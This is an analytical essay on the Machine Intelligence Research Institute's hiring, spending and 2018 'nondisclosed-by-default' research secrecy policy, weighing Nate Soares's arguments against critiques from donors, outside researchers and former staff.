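Shlegeris had come to think that MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability, because small differences in skill led to large differences in output. The work was abstract, and the team's Haskell code relied on concepts that made good programmers faster but held back anyone who struggled to learn them. (MIRI still hired people who knew no Haskell.) MIRI had few managers, so engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on, which required understanding the whole project. Shlegeris also put more weight on finding people who would do well in such an environment, and on getting to know them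 before offering a job.

In its December 2017 plan, MIRI expected hiring to become easier because engineers could carry out experiments without a researcher's independence. But by 2019 its recruiter was rejecting good engineers partly because they lacked that independence. Shlegeris thought it plausible that with more management capacity MIRI could have hired people who were "great in many ways" but did not meet its particular requirements. If he was right, both a shortage of talent and MIRI's limited management capacity held back its growth.

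### What the expansion cost

In every year after 2017, MIRI spent more than it had planned. The final figure for 2020 in this table is what MIRI expected in December 2020.

| Year | Planned spending | Actual spending | Main reasons for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.25M | Just under $2.1M | Researchers on the machine-learning agenda left |
| 2018 | $2.8M | Just over $3.75M | Workshops, internships, a new office, higher salaries |
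| 2019 | $3.5M (set in 2017), then $4.8M (set in 2018) | About $6M | Unclear; the later forecast excluded one-off costs |
| 2020 | $6.8M | Slightly over $7.4M | Moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic |

MIRI's overspending in 2018 was mostly deliberate. Donors had given more than it expected, and it put the extra money into recruitment, including the internships, the retraining grants and most of the workshop series. It also raised the salaries of existing staff who had accepted pay well below the market rate, and spent more than expected on lawyers to secure visas.

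MIRI spent about $300,000 on a new office in Berkeley. It had found few suitable places, and the best one was available from 1 November 2018, two months before MIRI could move in. The space was also too open for researchers who wanted quiet, so MIRI had to pay for renovations.

It is less clear why spending in 2019 exceeded even the revised forecast of $4.4–5.5 million. MIRI said only that $6 million was in line with the upper end of its private estimates from early in the year. Extra hiring is unlikely to be the whole reason, since MIRI had not exceeded its hiring goal. Some of the money may have gone toward the new office, as the forecast excluded moving costs.

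When MIRI set the goal of ten hires, it expected to spend $6.3 million over 2018 and 2019 combined. It spent about $9.75 million, or 55% more, and had eight new people at the end of the two years. Most of the money went to existing staff and ordinary operations rather than the new hires. Since MIRI had more money than it had planned for, a lack of money evidently wasn't what held hiring back, though with less it might have hired even fewer people.

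### The plan for ten more

MIRI assumed it would keep growing at the same rate and planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. To find them, it intended to run ten workshops in 2020 instead of eight.

The pandemic interrupted this within months, because the process depended on flying participants to a shared house. MIRI held its last AIRCS workshops in early 2020, and in March it moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas.

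One applicant's experience shows how MIRI's hiring pause became permanent. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*, Viktoriya describes applying from Russia in February 2020. Shlegeris rejected her after the quiz but sent a list of tasks, each about a week's work, that could earn her an interview. She completed one instead of applying to other American companies before a visa deadline. Two months later, Shlegeris told her that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he would add her to a list of people to contact when it resumed. She wrote on LessWrong in 2021 and received general career advice from him, but MIRI never contacted her about the job again. She found work in machine learning in Germany and later joined a training programme for alignment researchers in the United States.

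Viktoriya suspected that MIRI had stopped needing programmers by February 2020 and used the pandemic as an excuse. MIRI's plans from two months earlier make this unlikely. But she noted that MIRI had hired at least three other people during the pandemic, so COVID-19 alone does not explain the silence. A former staff member replied to her that MIRI tracked applications, but nobody checked whether people were being overlooked, and candidates whom the staff weren't sure how to evaluate could wait a long time or never get an answer.

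By the end of the year, MIRI no longer had a programme for new engineers to join. MIRI (2020) reported in December that its leaders were turning to other research and that some of the staff working on the new directions were leaving. It still expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, but it did not renew its goal of hiring ten more people. As of 2023, it had no further AIRCS workshops planned.

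## Why did MIRI keep most of its results private?

The engineers who worked on the new research directions could tell outsiders very little about them. MIRI introduced this secrecy in April 2017, in the same update that announced the research. At first it presented the secrecy as temporary, saying it would keep the exploratory work non-public "at least through late 2017" and decide in the autumn whether to make any projects public.

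MIRI's researchers did not know how much their work might also help capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Publishing it might therefore bring AGI slightly closer and leave less time for alignment. Privacy would also free researchers from weighing this risk for each new result.

MIRI had treated individual results this way before. Anna Salamon, whom Nate Soares quoted in 2018, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. The decision to release it reportedly took almost six months.

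In 2017 MIRI had held back one programme because it was unsure what the work might lead to. By November 2018 the temporary measure had become a general rule, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares wrote that most results discovered at MIRI would now "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Such decisions would usually be based on "a specific anticipated safety upside".

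According to Soares, MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because secrecy would have meant fewer recruits, less feedback and fewer donations. By 2018 it had more money, and it no longer thought outreach was what it did best. Soares believed most people working on AI safety were already trying to win others over, either openly or by choosing technical problems that would draw researchers into the field. MIRI would focus only on the research itself. In a comment on Bensinger's LessWrong post sharing the announcement, Ben Pace called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field, but he thought it made sense for an organisation that had set both aside.

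Soares said he was only describing how he thought about the decision, and did not expect his reasons to convince every rational person. His reasons are still worth testing separately, because some justify much less secrecy than others.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI hoped to eventually give AI developers a theory of how to build powerful optimizers that they could align. Soares used two analogies from mathematics to consider what else people might do with such a theory.

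One was interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors. A computer stores only a limited number of digits. If it keeps three decimal places, it may record the square root of 2 as 1.414. Squaring that gives 1.999, and the user can't see from the output how far rounding has shifted the answer. In interval arithmetic, the computer stores a lower and an upper bound that are certain to contain the true value, instead of a single number. The square root of 2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415, so its square, 2, must lie between 1.999 and 2.003.

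Interval arithmetic makes the computer do more work, and the user gains only a guarantee about the size of the error. Discovering this new kind of arithmetic carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. An alignment insight of this kind would help developers make an AI system safe without making AGI any easier to build. Soares thought MIRI should publish such insights as widely as possible, at least once they were fairly easy to explain, because they would do good only if developers adopted them.

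His other analogy was probability theory. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out its basics in 1654, while discussing how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. The theory alone can't recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can, without thinking much about probability, build a network that does. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms.

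Gradient descent trains an image classifier by reducing a measure of error that comes from a theory that began with gambling. The network typically assigns a probability to each possible label. If it gives the correct label a probability of *p*, a common measure of error is −ln *p*. For a picture of a cat that the network labels "cat" with a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the error falls to about 0.11.

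If a theory of alignment turned out to resemble probability theory, publishing it would help both people who wanted to make AI safer and people who wanted to make it more powerful. Soares said it was "much less clear" whether the effect would then be positive, but he did not claim that publication would do more harm than good.

MIRI could not know which analogy would fit its results, but one of the new directions sounds more like probability theory. MIRI was looking for foundations for optimization as broadly applicable as gradient descent, and a method that general would interest anyone who builds AI. However, Soares gave no example of alignment research that had already advanced capabilities. He relied on the history of science, in which deep insights have often had unexpected practical uses.

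The danger of publishing also depended on when AGI would arrive. Probability theory took centuries to become part of machine learning. If deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, capabilities researchers would have little time to turn MIRI's ideas into something useful, and MIRI's work would matter mainly if people could apply it directly to deep-learning systems. By this reasoning, MIRI should have become less afraid to publish as it increasingly expected that AGI might come soon. Soares replied that MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and that he was not comfortable with a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

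### The closed retreats

Soares also argued that nobody could tell in advance which insights would prove dangerous, because the important consequences might come five or ten years later. He concluded that MIRI should be cautious and accept "potentially very long" delays.

By itself, this argument would apply to nearly all basic research. Number theorists could not foresee that their work would protect credit card payments, but few people would conclude that they should have kept it secret. Soares also needed to claim that alignment and capabilities are unusually closely related, so that an idea about alignment is "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". Even if he was right, the benefits of publishing are as hard to predict as the harms. An outsider might use an idea to make AI safer in a way that nobody at MIRI had considered. Yet MIRI usually released results because it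 foresaw a specific benefit, while a merely possible harm was enough for it to keep a result private.

According to Soares, many of the researchers knew that an idea about alignment might help capabilities research in some way they could not predict. Working out the implications took a lot of effort, so they usually hadn't done it, and they tended to "flinch away" from the idea instead. A researcher who tries to have only publishable ideas must skip even those that are probably safe. In his view, the researchers were avoiding a wide area of thought that might contain most of the insights MIRI was looking for.

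Soares's evidence came from closed retreats and closed research rooms. Participants knew that nobody would share the ideas outside, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Researchers said they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went "further and wider". Soares said he had noticed the inhibition in himself too. MIRI had already told donors in 2017 that it was holding more internal retreats and fewer events like its earlier workshop and colloquium series.

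These reports are weak evidence that secrecy sped up the research. Soares did not say how many people gave them or whether anyone felt differently. A retreat also takes people away from email and everyday duties, which could have much the same effect. He described no comparison with a retreat where people were free to share what they heard. People may also brainstorm for longer without coming up with better ideas.

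MIRI had also partly created the inhibition that the policy relieved. Soares attributed some of the caution to the "conservative security mindset we try to encourage around here". But if researchers hold back ideas out of fear, removing the fear helps even if it was unfounded. Soares himself argued that even when a concern later looked "paranoid or silly", the researcher had gained by telling colleagues first and judging the danger afterwards.

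Some outsiders recognised the problem. David Manheim, another commenter on LessWrong, wrote that people in biosecurity face a similar one, because publicly discussing how to prevent an attack could give bad actors ideas. He agreed that a wall between what people think about and what they discuss "imposes a real cost".

The need for such a refuge is a clearer reason to keep discussions private than to keep finished results private. MIRI could have let researchers talk freely, reviewed what they found, and published whatever looked harmless. MIRI would probably answer that researchers who expect their results to be published will start screening their ideas again. That is plausible, but the retreats could not show whether it is true, because everyone at them expected near-total privacy.

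### Faraday's notebooks

Two of the reasons had little to do with danger. One was that explaining research takes time away from doing it. Soares wanted researchers to follow whatever they found most compelling without having to defend their intuitions to a wide audience. He noted that many startup founders find it easier to focus in "stealth mode", and that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people. Such people may find it easier to develop a new way of dividing up a problem because they don't have to keep translating it into language that others already use. Pace found this convincing and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of working alone in the 1940s with giving him lasting confidence in his own judgement. But Soares did not consider better focus a major reason in itself.

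MIRI had seen this trade-off differently 19 months earlier. In a footnote to its April 2017 update, it said that writing up results took time, but that this drawback would "often be smaller than the benefits of the writing process" and the papers it led to. Even in the 2018 announcement, Soares wrote that writing the logical induction paper had made its authors less confused. In its 2019 fundraising appeal, MIRI said that producing *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how training can lead to a system with goals of its own, had "significantly clarified our own thinking". So writing for outsiders was, at least sometimes, part of the research. MIRI's staff could still write for one another, but colleagues who share an author's assumptions are less likely to notice when an argument depends on them.

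The other reason was that half-formed ideas would not help many people. Soares compared MIRI's research at the time to Faraday's notebooks. He said most practical scientists could reasonably skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell's equations, and Faraday didn't need to promote them in the meantime. Soares expected MIRI's ideas to become more concise in time, though probably not as concise as Maxwell's equations.

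He had some evidence that outsiders were not missing much. Machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it had done the work. If others had been as worried as MIRI about the same confusions, he wrote, he would have seen a much greater downside to not sharing.

But the history of electromagnetism also supports the opposite conclusion. Faraday published his experimental research, and Maxwell, who worked elsewhere and was 40 years younger, used it to work out the mathematics. If Faraday had kept everything at the Royal Institution until somebody there could write down the equations, they might have taken much longer to find. Most readers get little from an unfinished idea, but someone the author doesn't know may be able to finish it. Soares allowed for this a little by inviting outsiders who cared about the same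 problems to get in touch or join MIRI. He also said he might share ideas early with a project that was sufficiently security-minded and interested in deconfusion.

This reason is also in some tension with the fear of helping capabilities research. If an idea is too confused for a safety researcher to use, a capabilities researcher will probably struggle with it too. The two reasons are compatible only if somebody might develop the idea over many years, which is the kind of future where Soares saw the most danger. But outside safety researchers would also have had those years to develop it.

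### Keeping the option to publish

MIRI could release a private result later, but it could not take back a published one. Soares wrote that waiting let MIRI keep the choice of which findings to develop further. It could also choose its audience: the public, other closed safety groups, or only groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. Its future staff would also know more about where an insight led.

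Conjecture, a later AI safety company, adopted the same default. It said that non-disclosure by default forced it to consider the long-term effects of each piece of research, so that it would not have to do "retroactive damage control". Conjecture was not against publishing in general, and some of its staff had previously released the weights of large language models, the trained numbers needed to run them.

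The argument for waiting is strong for a single dangerous result, but delay also does irreversible harm. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on a finding and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. If AGI arrived first, publishing would be useless. Delay does the most harm when AGI is near, which is also when Soares thought publication was least dangerous. His argument is therefore strongest if AGI is far off, although the first reason in his summary was that MIRI was in a hurry.

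### Objections from outside

Readers on LessWrong raised some of these drawbacks within days. Donald Hobson pointed out that MIRI had left future researchers out of its analysis. If AGI was far off, many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were still students, and they used MIRI's published work to learn the subject and find out whether they were suited to it. Hobson suggested that once MIRI understood an area well enough to be confident it was safe, it could put its rough notes online, because dedicated readers would still work through them. Posting notes largely answers the complaint that papers take too long to write. It doesn't help with ideas whose safety MIRI could not judge, but Hobson's proposal suggests that MIRI could have separated those ideas from the rest.

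A doctoral student who posted as TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world. He said it would be frustrating to spend years duplicating what MIRI already knew, though he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Soares had conceded in the announcement that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders.

John Maxwell made a point that partly favours isolation. He described how NASA may ask three independent teams to write the same software and then use the result that most versions agree on, because the versions are unlikely to have bugs in the same place. Separate alignment teams might likewise avoid sharing a fatal oversight, and secrecy helps keep them independent. But NASA's method also requires comparing the versions, and Maxwell said his proposal would work best if the teams could set their egos aside and combine their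 ideas. MIRI's policy isolated its research but set no date for comparing it with other teams' work.

A year later, someone asked Shlegeris in his public question-and-answer session whether the policy would deprive MIRI of useful criticism. He said he worried very little about losing critics who would not have engaged deeply anyway. He was more concerned about people like Paul Christiano of OpenAI, who had contributed significantly to MIRI's research and now had less access to the problems it was working on.

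Shlegeris's defence was that criticism had not changed MIRI's strategy much even when it was available. He said physicists had had a long time to learn which kinds of argument go wrong, but alignment researchers had not. In alignment, he thought, people with different intuitions might do better to work separately until one of them made progress that could convince the others. He accepted that engaging less with its critics probably made MIRI more likely to be "barking completely up the wrong tree", but he thought the risk was worth taking.

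This is the frankest defence of the policy, but it also gives MIRI's researchers more reason to want outsiders to check their work. If nobody in the field has reliable standards for judging an argument, neither do they. Shlegeris was right that public debate had rarely changed MIRI's course, but that could be because the critics were wrong or because MIRI was hard to persuade. Another participant in the session estimated that MIRI's leaders and Christiano had spent more than 25 hours, and possibly over 100, arguing about their research plans. By then they could describe each other's views reasonably well, so their disagreement alone does not show that MIRI had ignored him.

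Secrecy on several sides made such conversations harder. Shlegeris described talking to a safety researcher from another organisation when each knew things from work that they couldn't tell the other. One of them compared the pair to two people sliding on ice who have pushed off from each other and can't correct their course. Shlegeris found the situation "kind of concerning", but thought it might be healthy for research groups to go their own ways for five years and compare ideas when they were clearer.

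### How the policy worked inside MIRI

The 2018 announcement required an explicit decision to release a result but did not specify who would decide. In a comment on Evan Hubinger's post *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), Soares wrote that if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, then it should be, without "a bunch of bureaucracy". He added that the policy existed to help researchers, not to make them "jump through hoops".

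In practice, this gave the most cautious person on a project a good deal of power, since a single doubt meant that the choice was no longer obvious. Machine-learning researchers gain status by publishing, so Soares expected many of them to decide too quickly that something was safe. He wanted the decision not to publish to be socially rewarded, not merely permitted. He had earlier described a stricter procedure for the closed retreats, where releasing an idea needed everyone's active support and might involve an irritating process. The two descriptions are consistent if the stricter procedure applied only to ideas from those retreats, but he did not say so.

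Hubinger obtained an exception for his whole agenda. He believed he needed to collaborate with both safety researchers and the wider machine-learning community, and MIRI agreed that his work would remain public by default. He would still review it for possible harm, but would try to publish anything he didn't think posed a meaningful risk. In 2018, a LessWrong reader had raised the similar idea of being careful with fundamental insights about intelligence while working more openly on the safety of existing machine learning.

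A member of LessWrong's staff welcomed Hubinger's decision and quoted his own advice to a friend: "Do not accept secrets lightly." He warned that people who hold secrets can find talking to outsiders too much effort, because they fear letting something slip, and that they can't explain the true reasons for their beliefs. MIRI was one of his examples, though he did not think everyone should avoid working there.

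Colleagues could not always talk freely to each other either. A former researcher later recalled being told not even to ask what others were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could put people with similar interests in touch. Another participant remembered long discussions about where the limits were. A project's leader could keep both its results and its direction private, but people disagreed about whether they could reveal who was working on it.

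Later critics thought that secrecy among MIRI's own researchers defeated the purpose of the policy. They argued that if MIRI trusted its staff to understand the danger, it should have wanted them to exchange ideas as easily as possible. Others replied that intelligence agencies and ordinary companies also restrict information to those who need it, because each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. But Soares's strongest argument for secrecy was that it let people share ideas with colleagues before worrying about the consequences, and researchers lost much of that benefit where they could not ask one another about their work.

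MIRI still published a good deal of work under the policy. In 2019 its researchers published an essay on approaches to alignment that avoid models of humans, a guide for new research groups, and *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A philosophy journal accepted a paper on decision theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein. Abram Demski wrote publicly about his move away from a traditional approach to decision theory. One outside researcher whom MIRI funded said the policy had no direct effect on them, because they had always used their own judgement and published most of their work.

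Staff on the private projects could disclose much less. Shlegeris could tell the public that his technical work involved "thinking about various kinds of math and implementing things related to the math". He invited people to ask him anything and said that being unable to answer everything was his problem, not theirs.

In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee suggested that people slightly overstate how much the organisation had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. That fits the reasons Soares gave, several of which would also have applied to harmless research. But MIRI did not say why it kept a particular result private, so outsiders could not tell whether the result was dangerous or nobody had found time to write it up.

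## What did the secrecy cost staff, outside researchers and donors?

In its 2018 announcement, MIRI predicted that keeping its research private would have five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge how good they were.
- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get less feedback from visitors and other outsiders.
- It would find it harder to raise money, because donors could see less of what they were paying for.
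- It would have to put up with the "social costs and logistical overhead" of keeping secrets.

Soares expected these drawbacks to be "substantial". He promised to work hard on recruitment and was not very worried about helping other researchers less, but he thought MIRI would probably face the remaining drawbacks in full. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's own research significantly.

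Recruitment went roughly as he predicted. MIRI added eight research staff in two years against a goal of about ten, but it had to find them in person. Shlegeris handled admissions to the AIRCS workshops, taught at them, and did most of the technical interviews for engineers. He also led a group of effective altruists on a road trip along the East Coast to meet readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. A group that publishes its code can let strangers contribute and hire the best of them, which costs much less than flying people to workshops in Bodega Bay.

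Shlegeris blamed MIRI's missed target on the high technical standard and the shortage of managers, so secrecy was probably not the main reason. But candidates also had to decide with very little information, as Milchior had found. MIRI also required anyone working on the projects it found most exciting to live in Berkeley. It did not give secrecy as the reason, but the rule excluded remote collaborators whom a public project could have tried out.

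### Judging work that donors could not see

Donors to a research charity can usually read its papers or ask somebody who has. Many donors interested in AI safety used a yearly guide by Larks, a forum member with a background in finance. In *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, he compares his role to that of a securities analyst. Each year from 2016, he assessed what the organisations had produced relative to their budgets and checked how long their reserves would last. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019) referred donors who cared about AI to his conclusions.

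Larks had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends on the staff and had donated for many years. But by December 2017, almost a year before MIRI announced its policy, he was already finding its work harder to judge. When he asked for the year's main achievements, MIRI mostly pointed him to posts on a research forum. Larks thought MIRI should turn such work into papers, and worried that it might produce valuable research that was "increasingly illegible from the outside". So some of the difficulty came from MIRI writing fewer papers, which it might have done even if it had not feared speeding up AI.

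A year later, Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, apart from a few items that mostly explained earlier ideas. He found this awkward. He did not want donors to push MIRI into revealing something dangerous if secrecy was necessary, but he thought that funding anyone who said their work was important and had to be secret would attract charlatans. Larks also listed less flattering explanations. The researchers might have found nothing worth publishing, enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or be doing something wrong.

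Larks then considered how a donor could get around the problem. He would have accepted the word of people with an impeccable moral code that he understood, but he did not think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met that standard. He also considered that employees might expose wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas, or that a few major donors could read the private research and vouch for it to everyone else. He wrote that if MIRI was already doing the latter, it was keeping this secret from him.

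Inspection by major donors would have been the most useful of these, because it could reveal honest failure as well as misconduct. An employee who believes in a project has nothing to report, even if the project is failing. MIRI's leaders eventually said that the research had failed, not that anyone had misbehaved.

Larks gave MIRI nothing in 2018 or 2019. Both times he said first that he could not "in good faith" donate because of the lack of disclosure, and gave MIRI's already large budget as a further reason. In 2018 he gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

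In 2019 Larks's only new evidence about the private research was MIRI's statement that progress had been slower than it had hoped. He gave this little weight because he thought such statements mostly reflected how optimistic an organisation was or how keen it was to sell itself. That is usually a sensible rule, but this statement was a real warning, and a year later MIRI's leaders gave up on the programme as their main effort. Without papers to compare the statement with, Larks could not tell whether it was a warning or modesty.

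A reader who replied to Larks was less troubled. He had mixed feelings about the policy and thought it was bad for recruitment and for intellectual life outside MIRI, but he did not worry that MIRI would abuse it. He expected the staff to be "largely chugging along", with more direction than three or four years earlier. He was confident because of what he already thought of the people at MIRI, and a donor who didn't know them did not have that reason for confidence.

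### Why the money kept coming

MIRI's finances stayed healthy for at least two years after the announcement. It raised about $4.3 million in the first eleven months of 2018, but nearly all of that arrived before donors had heard of the policy, so its reserves are more informative. At the end of 2018, they covered about a year and a half of planned spending. By Larks's estimate, MIRI had $9.35 million in cash and pledges a year later, enough for about 1.4 years, even though its planned budget had grown by $2 million.

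Much of this money came from Open Philanthropy, which in October 2017 recommended $3.75 million over three years, after giving $500,000 the year before. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The favourable review of logical induction came from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found such a researcher who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

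All of this happened before MIRI adopted the policy, and the decisive evidence was a published paper. Open Philanthropy made its next grant three months after MIRI announced the policy. The grant was worth $2,652,500 over two years, including money added in November 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists the same grant at $6,243,750. Good Ventures funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so another funder probably supplied the other $1.46 million.

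Open Philanthropy recommended $4.25 million in its two general grants before MIRI stopped publishing most of its results, and about $10.4 million afterwards. Its stated reasons hardly changed. Both announcements of the later grants refer to the pros and cons in earlier write-ups, written when MIRI's research was mostly public, and neither mentions the nondisclosure policy.

Open Philanthropy had changed how it decided on the amounts, however. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read material from each organisation, discussed it and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Each grant was the average of their votes. If one of five members voted to give an organisation $5 million and the rest voted for nothing, it would get $1 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority voting to leave room for individual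 judgement. This suits speculative research, where a lone well-informed enthusiast may be right. It also lets an organisation get a large grant without convincing most of the members.

The committee did not solve the problem Larks had described. Open Philanthropy admitted that it was providing less oversight and vetting than it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes thought it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. It did not say whether the committee saw any of MIRI's private research. A small donor who assumed from the grants that somebody had checked the work could easily have been mistaken.

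Donors mainly relied on what they had known before the research became private. They had read "Logical Induction" or trusted somebody who had, and they knew MIRI's staff and shared their view of the danger from AI. In 2017, Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values and long history in the field among its reasons for funding MIRI. These are decent reasons to fund a group for a while, but they don't show whether a particular project is working. The largest grant came in February 2020, ten months before MIRI reported that the programme had largely failed.

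Soares was therefore wrong about the money, at least MIRI's income. The secrecy instead harmed donors, who had to decide with worse information.

### Outside researchers

Soares doubted that MIRI's private code would have helped other researchers, and nobody outside MIRI can check. The best comparison is with work that MIRI did publish. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which had co-authors from OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contained no experiments and mostly introduced concepts and terms, yet Larks called it excellent. Some of MIRI's conceptual work was evidently useful to outsiders long before anybody could reduce it to a few equations. But MIRI releases what it expects to be useful, so the unpublished work was probably less valuable on average.

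Larks also worried that secrecy would attract fewer new researchers. In his view, the field grew when someone described an interesting problem and attracted people who liked such problems. When those people solved some of the problems, the field gained prestige and attracted more people. A group that hides its best work loses both effects and can make the whole field look unproductive. MIRI was a large part of the field in 2018, so this may have mattered more than the loss of any single result.

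The feedback MIRI lost is harder to measure. In 2019, two academic philosophers published critiques of functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how a rational agent should choose. Larks thought most of their objections were mistaken, but they convinced him that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were criticising. He suspected that secrecy had since worsened MIRI's isolation from academia. MIRI replied that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had recently accepted one of its papers on the subject. Outsiders could assess MIRI's decision theory only because MIRI had published it, and they could not do the same for the new research directions.

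In the best reply to this, a LessWrong commenter said he did not think anyone had checked MIRI's work much more carefully when it was public. Most academics and companies had no interest in it. A few people on the forum engaged with it, including Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai, an independent thinker on decision theory. But Christiano and Dai had mostly said they didn't see why the research would succeed. The commenter thought they were unlikely to go further and prove it would fail, so he did not expect MIRI to lose much criticism by working in private.

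This is a fair description of agent foundations, where critics had few definite predictions to test, but it is less convincing for software. An experienced programmer can often see that a design will fail on larger problems, or knows that somebody tried it 20 years ago. "I don't see why this would work" is also useful criticism if several capable people say it after trying seriously to understand the idea, because the argument may have a gap.

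MIRI could have sought outside criticism without full publication by asking a few outside experts to examine its private research in confidence. It had told Open Philanthropy about logical induction on similar terms in 2016. The same commenter wanted MIRI to write up at least a few clear results over the next few years, partly because he remembered how poorly its work had fared with reviewers before "Logical Induction" came out.

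Nobody can know whether critics would have saved the programme or ended it sooner. Ending it sooner would still have been very valuable, because MIRI was spending more each year and planned to keep growing.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, gave the fullest account of the social harms of the secrecy in two long LessWrong posts in late 2021. She was the former researcher who recalled the rule against asking colleagues about their projects.

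An executive had to put people with similar interests in touch, so the research depended on how much that executive noticed. In 2018, Soares counted unexpected connections between separate lines of work among the best signs that the new directions were going well. Researchers usually find such connections by describing their problems to each other. An executive has to recognise that two researchers' problems are related before introducing them, and that may be the hard part.

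Taylor also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, because they feared that discussing the question openly would make AI come sooner. In her view, this made the restrictions hard to criticise, since she could not easily explain what she wasn't allowed to discuss. Later, in 2018, she and colleagues at the Median Group, a small research organisation, published a model that listed past insights in AI and used their rate of discovery to estimate how long AGI would take. They found that the rate had been roughly constant since 1945. Larks reviewed the model favourably and did not suggest that it was dangerous. If her blog post would have resembled this model, the people who discouraged her were being very cautious.

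Her first-hand account covers an earlier, less settled arrangement than the 2018 policy. She had left by July 2017, 16 months before MIRI announced nondisclosure by default. MIRI may have later relaxed the rules between colleagues, or tightened them as more staff moved to private projects. Her posts also covered much more than research secrecy, and commenters disputed many of her conclusions.

The replies mostly added to her account of the secrecy itself. One participant remembered long discussions about the limits, which suggests that the staff had some say in the rules.

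Some commenters defended the restrictions by comparing them to classified government work, but governments have also found that research suffers when scientists can't talk to one another. At Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, Robert Oppenheimer held regular colloquia where scientists from different divisions heard about each other's work, although the general in charge preferred to keep the divisions apart.

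Classified work also comes with protections that MIRI never announced for its own research. Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information requires the official who classifies something to set a date or event for its release, and forbids classifying it to hide inefficiency or a mistake. Inspectors and members of Congress can examine many secret programmes on the public's behalf. MIRI had a board, but it set no release dates for its private work and named no outsider who could examine that work and tell donors whether it was sound. With about 20 researchers, MIRI could not copy a government's procedures, but it could have asked one trusted person to review the work for donors.

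Secrecy also affected some people's motivation. A researcher who had worked at MIRI later described a "somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive work. The staff had always assumed that "something would happen" if they discovered something good enough, but this researcher never knew what. Scientists who publish can see whether others use their ideas, whereas even a successful result at MIRI might have had no effect outside the organization until somebody made a decision that nobody had planned. The researcher still thought that some work should be private.

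In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter said that a few people had told him MIRI's confidentiality norms had harmed them. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky were entitled to work closely only with people who accepted such terms, and that others had good reason to be cautious about accepting them. But a recruit could not easily know what they were agreeing to, because the details of the work were confidential.

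The secrecy may also have harmed the new programme's staff when the programme ended. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that some of them were leaving because MIRI was moving away from the work they were especially suited to. Programmers usually show employers what they have built, and academics list their papers. These people had spent up to three years on code they could not show or describe in any detail. None of them has said publicly that this hurt their career, and good programmers were in demand, but having no work to show was a disadvantage for anyone who wanted to continue in research.

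### A donor's questions in 2025

Donors were still asking about MIRI's past work in December 2025, when it was raising money mainly for policy and communications. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked for a list of what MIRI had produced in recent years and how much that work had cost. He thought that withholding this might be reasonable with large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. He suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say roughly what kind of work they involved, how many hours they had taken, and whether they were still going.

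A MIRI employee answered that the nondisclosure policy was not the reason MIRI had no complete list. MIRI published some of its outputs and some budget figures, but it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things that each had a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. He distinguished donors who were content to pay for such experiments from those who wanted to buy a specific, known product, and wrote that the second group should give MIRI less.

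The reader was not satisfied. He pointed out that other charities, such as Rethink Priorities and the Clean Air Task Force, also changed direction often and still had to answer such questions. He asked which of MIRI's projects had been great successes, how MIRI could tell, and which failures had been reasonable bets at the time.

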